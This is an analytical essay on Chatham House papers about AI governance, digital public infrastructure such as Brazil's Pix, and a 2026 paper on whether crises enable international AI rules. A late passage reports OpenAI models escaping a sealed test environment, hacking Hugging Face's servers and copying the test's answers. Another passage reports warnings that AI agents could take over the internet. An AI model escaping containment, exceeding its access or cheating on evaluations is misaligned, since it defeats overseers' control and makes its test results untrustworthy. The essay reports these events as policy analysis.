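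The contributors agree that a few companies shouldn't decide the future of AI alone, but they differ on who else should have power. Jackson would build a national institution, Jones considers an international one, and Siminyu trusts local communities more. Schneider sees a European treaty as the basis for global rules, provided countries can adapt it. Gwagwa considers the EU's AI Act, a separate law, paternalistic towards Africa because African countries may have to follow it to reach European markets.

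Tarkowski and Siminyu also differ over openness. A small community that makes everything open can end up giving its work to the companies it wants to be independent of. Both praise Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collects recordings of the Māori language. Tarkowski presents it as an open-source success, while Siminyu admires it for a licence that restricts who may use the recordings, so that foreign companies can't turn them into products and sell them back to the Māori.

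### Pix and the idea of digital public infrastructure

The 2025 paper deals mostly with more basic technology. In *The case for expanding digital public infrastructure*, Wilkinson, Wilkinson and Krasodomski (2025) argue that governments should build more digital public infrastructure (DPI). They use the term both for shared systems, such as digital identity, and for the principles behind them. The most important principle is that the systems should be open and interoperable, meaning that different organisations can connect to them and exchange data.

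Brazil's payment system, Pix, is a good example. Before building it, the central bank set up a working group with dozens of companies, small businesses and users, according to CITP's *Fintech regulation and digital sovereignty*. A small team at the bank then developed the technology and published the technical standards so that others could connect their apps and websites. The service opened in late 2020. Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, says it works at any hour, costs individuals nothing and connects virtually every bank and financial technology company in the country. A customer of one bank can therefore send money within seconds to a shopkeeper who uses another.

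On average, Pix costs merchants 0.22 per cent of a sale, compared with 2.2 per cent for credit cards. The 2025 paper reports 153 million users, and Financial IT, a trade publication, later reported more than 178 million.

Pix is also more of a state monopoly than the word "open" suggests. In India, a public network handles instant payments while private companies compete to offer the apps. ProMarket's *The Political Economy of Brazil's Pix Payment System* (2025) classes Pix as a monopoly in both of these layers. Financial IT stresses that banks and new companies have equal access to it. Both descriptions can be true, since companies compete for customers on a system that the central bank owns and runs. "Public infrastructure" can therefore involve very different degrees of state control.

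### Better services, more control and lower costs

Wilkinson and colleagues first argue that shared systems serve citizens better. Someone in Britain may have separate numbers for tax, national insurance, the health service, a passport and a driving licence, and must prove their identity again to each bank or shop. The government of Estonia, which has a single digital identity, claims to save more than 1,400 years of working time and 2 per cent of GDP annually. Cheaper and easier services can also raise costs because people use them more, according to *DPI is the new global tech bet*, Biometric Update's 2025 report on another study.

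The evidence from emergencies is more striking. The Chatham House paper describes how Ukraine's government app, Diia, opened shortly before the full-scale Russian invasion and soon let people buy war bonds and report Russian troop movements. Before a forecast flood in Bangladesh, the government used digital identity and payments to send $37 to each person likely to be affected. During the pandemic, countries with such systems reached three times as many people with emergency payments as countries without them. But those countries may have had more capable governments to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

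On sovereignty, the authors want countries to gain more control, but think complete self-sufficiency is probably impossible even for the US and China. They worry that a state able to cut off one large economy can threaten others, a danger that became clear in 2022 when governments called for Russian banks to be removed from SWIFT, the international payment messaging network. With a domestic payment system, people in a country that was cut off could at least keep paying each other.

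Estonia has gone further by keeping a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a guarded data centre under Estonian jurisdiction, in case of a Russian attack. Its public bodies and approved companies exchange data through X-Road, a system Estonia built on open-source software that other countries can use.

However, the Chatham House paper finds that this approach has limits in expensive fields such as cloud computing, where a few companies rent out computing power and storage. According to the paper, Europe's cloud project, GAIA-X, isn't close to being an alternative to Amazon or Microsoft. Even Diia kept running during the war by moving to cloud servers with the help of American companies. The paper concludes that governments "must temper their sovereign ambitions" where established companies are strong and the investment needed is high. Advanced AI fits that description well. The success of Pix is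 therefore weak evidence for Jackson's corporation, because a small team could build a national payment system but not a leading AI model.

Advanced economies spend about $250 per person each year on government digital projects, while the rest of the world spends about $14, according to an estimate by David Eaves of University College London cited in the Chatham House paper. Closing the gap would cost nearly $1.4 trillion a year. Poorer countries can't find that money, so the paper recommends that they reuse shared software. MOSIP, an open-source identity system, began with $28 million from donors and runs on an estimated $5 million to $7 million a year. More than 25 countries have engaged with the project, and the system has over 100 million users. These sums cover the shared software, but each country must still enrol its people, train staff and keep the system secure.

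Some of the economic evidence needs care. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, cut the cost of checking a customer's identity from $10–$12 to about 20 cents, and the number of Indian adults with bank accounts more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. But the study that Biometric Update describes attributes the spread of banking to several policies, of which digital identity was only one. CSEP, an Indian think tank, warns more generally that user and transaction figures measure adoption and don't show whether incomes or employment rose. The successes cited also include Kenya's M-PESA, but a telephone company, Safaricom, runs it, so its record is evidence for mobile payments more than for public ownership.

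### Surveillance and the role of the public

The authors accept that a system connecting a person's identity, payments and records could be very useful to a repressive government. They write that officials can monitor digital payments more easily, that a single identity could help a state profile its citizens, and that police could use biometric data for facial recognition. They argue that these systems, like any other infrastructure, need democratic oversight, legal safeguards and public accountability.

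They also suggest borrowing an Indian proposal that would let people use one standard set of consent forms to control which organisations receive their data. The Chatham House paper recommends something similar for Britain. Such forms would protect people better from careless companies than from the state, which can often use data without asking. Estonia handles that problem better by letting citizens see who has looked at their data, a practice that speakers praised in a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #98 Universal Principles Local Realities Multistakeholder Pathways for DPI*. Even this works only if courts and regulators can punish officials who misuse their access. The authors' case is therefore much stronger for democracies with independent institutions than for the many other countries that might adopt the same software.

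In *Why Digital Public Infrastructures* (2026), Mila T Samdub argues that the public has too small a role in such projects. The study, published by Tarkowski's own organisation, Open Future, finds this gap in all three settings it examines. The 2025 paper is open to the same criticism, since its four recommendations are mostly about what governments should do: establish a political mandate, hire technical staff, choose early projects by comparing costs and benefits, and join international networks. Citizens appear largely as people whose concerns the government must address.

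The paper recommends fixing poor delivery by hiring better people. It calls for competitive salaries, clearer purchasing rules and agencies with the freedom to experiment, such as Britain's Government Digital Service. It acknowledges that short-sighted leaders and tight budgets will make this difficult. Most of its examples are successes, so it is a better guide to what these systems can do than to how often they fail.

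### The proposals since publication

The British government provided an early test when it announced mandatory digital identities in 2025, initially for checking whether someone has the right to work. The authors welcomed the commitment but wanted a system that could also improve healthcare and taxation. In *Britain's plans for digital IDs don't go far enough*, Seth (2025) interviewed Rowan Wilkinson that December about what Britain could learn from Ukraine. Extending the scheme might make it more useful, but would also increase the harm if the safeguards failed.

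Governments have taken up parts of the AI proposals too. According to the 2025 paper, by October 2025 Britain's AI plan called for computing power that the public sector would own or allocate, and Europe, Canada, Japan, India and Singapore were also pursuing public AI. Britain's plan would supply the computing power that Jackson's proposed corporation needed, but it would not create the corporation. There has been less progress towards an international laboratory, and the unit later decided that a body like CERN would have to wait.

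Open models have done better than Tarkowski feared, largely because of Chinese developers. The 2025 paper lists DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen among the leading open models and says the US is behind China in this field. Schools and small companies therefore have the alternatives Tarkowski wanted, but many of the best come from large companies in another AI superpower, and few come from public or community projects like BLOOM.

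In March 2026, Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says* reported that the International Monetary Fund wants finance ministries to build shared digital systems instead of paying for isolated projects. The article also gives a newer reason to build them, which is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, will be more useful in countries where public services are already connected.

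## The 2026 paper on AI crises and the commentary that followed

The unit's earlier papers proposed ways for governments to cooperate in ordinary times, such as agreeing on a vocabulary for platform rules or paying jointly for software. By March 2026 its staff no longer expected this to be enough for the most advanced AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules are close to impossible at present. They think a serious crisis could make such rules possible, and that the quality of the rules will depend on preparation. All four authors worked in the unit, and the Ford Foundation supported the project.

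The paper presents three kinds of crisis as the most likely but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. A failure at one of the few big AI providers could disable the banks and hospitals that depend on it. Autonomous weapons could misidentify a target and start a war, or a small group could use AI to make a pathogen.

### Four barriers to agreement

Rivalry between the US and China is the biggest barrier to international rules on AI. Most leading AI companies are American, so the US can regulate them at home and gains little by binding itself in a treaty. China won't let outsiders inspect confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Each country hopes to gain a decisive advantage before the other. The EU, Britain and most developing countries worry more about losing investment or access to the technology than about the lack of rules.

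International institutions are also weak. The UN can't overrule its members, and because it works by consensus, it tends to settle on what the least willing state will accept. The paper adds that the "Brussels effect", which the unit had examined in 2024 in relation to platform rules, has not yet appeared in AI.

AI companies also have far more money than the officials who might regulate them. The paper cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in capital projects in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than major laboratories spend in a week, according to the paper. These figures overstate the gap, because a regulator doesn't have to build data centres to test a model. But it does need access and skilled staff, and companies mostly decide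 what to show it and can offer higher salaries.

The paper's comparison of the two leading countries is less reliable. It puts private AI investment in the US at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment in 2025 at $98 billion, but the Chinese figure isn't limited to private money.

Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. Trust in science and the media has fallen in many democracies, and companies run most tests of their own models. States that can't agree on what an AI system can do will struggle to agree on limits for it, or on whether someone has broken them.

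### Three past crises

Wilkinson and colleagues looked for evidence that a shock can remove such barriers. They did desk research, interviewed unnamed crisis experts, and chose three crises that had produced different kinds of response.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the paper's best case. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value, by the paper's figure, and hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to act, and they understood how panic spreads between banks. They lent to banks, guaranteed them and bailed them out. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments created the Financial Stability Board from an older and weaker body. New rules followed, including the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold. Some of these rules apply automatically, so a bank comes under closer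 supervision once its score for importance to the financial system passes a set level. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis hurt them too, and the paper warns that the same could happen with AI.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was much smaller. It used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In England it locked files at 34 per cent of National Health Service trusts and cost the service £92 million. Global losses came to about $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the early response, mostly through informal contacts. A researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name.

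Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Little changed internationally, according to the paper, because no institution had the authority to act. The paper also says the attack helped clarify which targets states should leave alone in cyberspace. But its own footnote dates the UN norms on this to 2015, before the attack, so the attack may have strengthened those norms but can't have created them.

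COVID-19 was by far the worst of the three. Governments recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet countries responded differently, from Sweden's voluntary measures to China's mass quarantines, and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. Even in the Pandemic Agreement that followed, guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparation is non-binding or missing. Wilkinson and colleagues blame weak institutions, disputes about where the virus came from, and politicians treating scientific advice as partisan.

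### What turns a crisis into lasting rules

Political scientists call a rare, visible shock that draws attention to a problem and weakens resistance to change a "focusing event". Its effect soon fades as attention moves on and the old interests recover. According to the paper, four factors decide whether governments achieve anything lasting in that time:

- **Framing:** people need to see the event as a shared threat and not as one company's or country's accident.
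- **Legitimate authority:** someone whom others accept, such as a regulator or a group of experts, must be able to take decisions quickly.
- **Existing pathways:** laws, forums or emergency procedures must already be in place, because a crisis speeds up such mechanisms but rarely creates them.
- **Aligned incentives:** enough governments and companies must still want the new rules once the emergency is over.

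The paper isn't consistent about this list. Its "key lessons" describe the event most likely to help as one with an undeniable cause or harm, equal damage to all the major powers, experts whom people already trust, and institutions already working in the field. Aligned incentives are no longer a separate item, although equal damage is one way to produce them. The conclusion returns to the original four and adds technical innovation. The difference matters because governments can strengthen an institution in advance but can't arrange for a disaster to hurt everyone equally, so good preparation could still fail.

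### Agreements drafted in advance

The paper's most distinctive recommendation is that governments draft agreements now and keep them ready. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which states agreed to phase down HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years before a deal became politically possible. Informal discussions alongside the official negotiations had also let countries try out ideas without committing to them.

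A draft for AI crises would need a fixed core setting out its scope and main obligations, with modules that governments could use or leave out depending on the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce it where possible. States could also agree in advance on "red lines", such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, that would trigger a particular response if crossed.

Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle compliance in general terms in the first draft, but also suggest postponing the hard questions about enforcement and sovereignty until the agreement takes effect. The US and China disagree most on those questions, so a draft that leaves them unanswered would save time on wording but might still leave diplomats deadlocked in the middle of an emergency.

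Other recommendations require less of rival powers. The paper proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with funding for it, and letting institutes in allied countries form joint rapid-response teams. A CERN for AI, an idea discussed in the unit's 2024 collection, might be feasible later. Governments would define in advance what triggers their emergency powers, which would be subject to the courts and public scrutiny. They would also open private channels to one another, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and hold crisis exercises. Companies would set up emergency contacts with governments, and developers would build in ways to halt or restrict their systems.

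The paper also has advice for middle powers. They can offer neutral places to negotiate, they hold swing votes in international bodies, and some control parts of the supply chain. Varela Sandoval, the visiting fellow among the four authors, had led a companion paper a month earlier, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). It recommends four ways for such countries to gain more control over AI, including specialising in a particular part of the supply chain. A country that other states depend on in this way would also have more influence after a crisis.

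### Weaknesses in the argument

The paper's three chosen cases can't show how often crises lead to better rules, because it doesn't count the crises that changed nothing. Of the three, only the financial crisis clearly produced strong international rules, and the governments involved already regulated banks together.

The closest precedent for AI may be the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, after which Cold War rivals signed binding agreements on nuclear safety. The paper mentions Chernobyl several times but doesn't cover it in detail. Kigali shows the value of a ready draft, but the paper describes no disaster that led to it, so it is evidence that patient negotiation can work without a crisis.

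COVID-19 is evidence against the thesis, because it killed millions of people but led to little new international governance. The paper argues that the pandemic lacked the right conditions, and acknowledges that climate change has also failed to produce adequate commitments. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. The paper doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough, so if a future AI crisis produced no new governance, one could always claim that some condition had been missing.

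By the paper's own tests, many AI crises would look more like COVID-19 than the 2008 financial crisis. China could blame the US if an American company's model caused the damage, and the US could blame China if the model were Chinese. The company responsible would hold most of the evidence. An attack by autonomous weapons would have a victim and a culprit, so it would do little to align the two powers' interests. A financial crash caused by AI fits the theory best, because it would probably hurt both powers and central banks already know how to work together.

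Preparation also requires some of the cooperation that the paper considers unachievable. But the paper argues that governments find it easier to discuss a draft before anything is at stake, and that some bodies can act without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules beforehand, and they don't claim that crises are desirable or reliably help. On those terms, their recommendations are sensible, because hotlines and well-funded institutes would be useful even if the theory about crises were wrong. The claim that agreement will probably have to wait for a disaster has much weaker support.

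### A change of policy without a catastrophe

Events soon challenged that claim. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By early June, President Trump had asked developers to let government agencies test new models for 30 days before release. The US and China had also said they would resume AI safety talks, on hold since 2024. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes both steps and calls the reaction to Mythos a rare opportunity for international policy on crises.

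The March paper had described AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers and predicted that this would change within two years. It changed in about three months, without a catastrophe. However, neither the voluntary testing nor the talks created binding rules, so the paper's narrower claim about such rules still held.

Chatham House published at least five articles on these subjects between April and October. It is unclear whether the unit's staff wrote any of them, so they are better read as part of the institute's wider debate than as the unit's position. The June article, which is the closest to the crisis paper, suggests that middle powers should strengthen the network of AI safety institutes for emergencies, and that Switzerland, Singapore or the UK should host private channels between governments.

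That plan depends on access to American models, and that access proved unreliable. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. The EU had been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that such bans also shut out foreign safety institutes and so leave everyone less ready for a crisis. This is a serious problem for the March paper, which relies on those institutes as trusted authorities, because an institute can't diagnose a failure in a model it has never been able to test.

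In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during a test, hacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and copied the test's answers. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Washington and Beijing were arguing that week about whose models other countries should use, although the models' capabilities mattered more. Yet the incident didn't become the kind of focusing event the unit had described. It caused little visible damage, both companies released few details, and some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating to advertise its technology.

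The other two articles deal with rivalry and cooperation between states. According to the April article on AI export controls, chip restrictions alone will largely fail to slow China because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) urges Britain to help other middle powers work together.

### Krasodomski on loss of control and the G20

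Of the autumn articles, only Krasodomski's certainly come from the unit. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (September 2026), Krasodomski argues that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but that it shouldn't become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

The warning was probably the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave on 12 September. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that he said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He wanted the industry to slow down and proposed a plan for companies and governments.

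Krasodomski's two concerns follow from the unit's earlier work. Tarkowski had argued in the 2024 collection that licensing AI developers would favour large companies, and safety rules designed for today's leading laboratories could have the same effect. The March paper had identified rivalry with China as the main obstacle to any agreement.

Britain had by then started looking for an international agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to act as an "honest broker" for a deal. On 30 November Burnham put human control of AI at the centre of the presidency. His proposed Manchester Compact would cover people's ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts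 Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

Days later, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could use the presidency to lead on global safeguards against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the US and China.

The condition Krasodomski sets is the one the March paper described as almost impossible to meet, so the diagnosis still matches the claim, made nine months earlier, that better-designed summits couldn't resolve the conflict between the main players. The hope of meeting that condition without a crisis is new, and there was some reason for it, because the two powers had scheduled an AI dialogue for September. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested using the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

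The two positions are easier to reconcile if the G20 agreement is preparation for a crisis. The March paper accepted that international meetings can give states a common language and help them agree on red lines. Governments also used the G20 in 2008, the most successful case in the paper. A compact that set up incident reporting before an emergency would give governments something to build on, even if it was not binding at first.

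However, the March paper says the British government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment, which makes it harder for Britain to present itself as neutral between Washington and Beijing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government also intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Britain could follow the unit's advice on emergency powers and a stronger safety institute without waiting for the other G20 members.

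Some of the Compact's three elements would also meet more resistance than others. Both powers could endorse human control in principle, and Xi Jinping had already called for it in Shanghai in July. Incident reporting would require more from them, though neither would have to open its models to the other. Independent safety checks would be the hardest to agree, because they could require outside access to model weights and training, which, according to the March paper, China can't accept.
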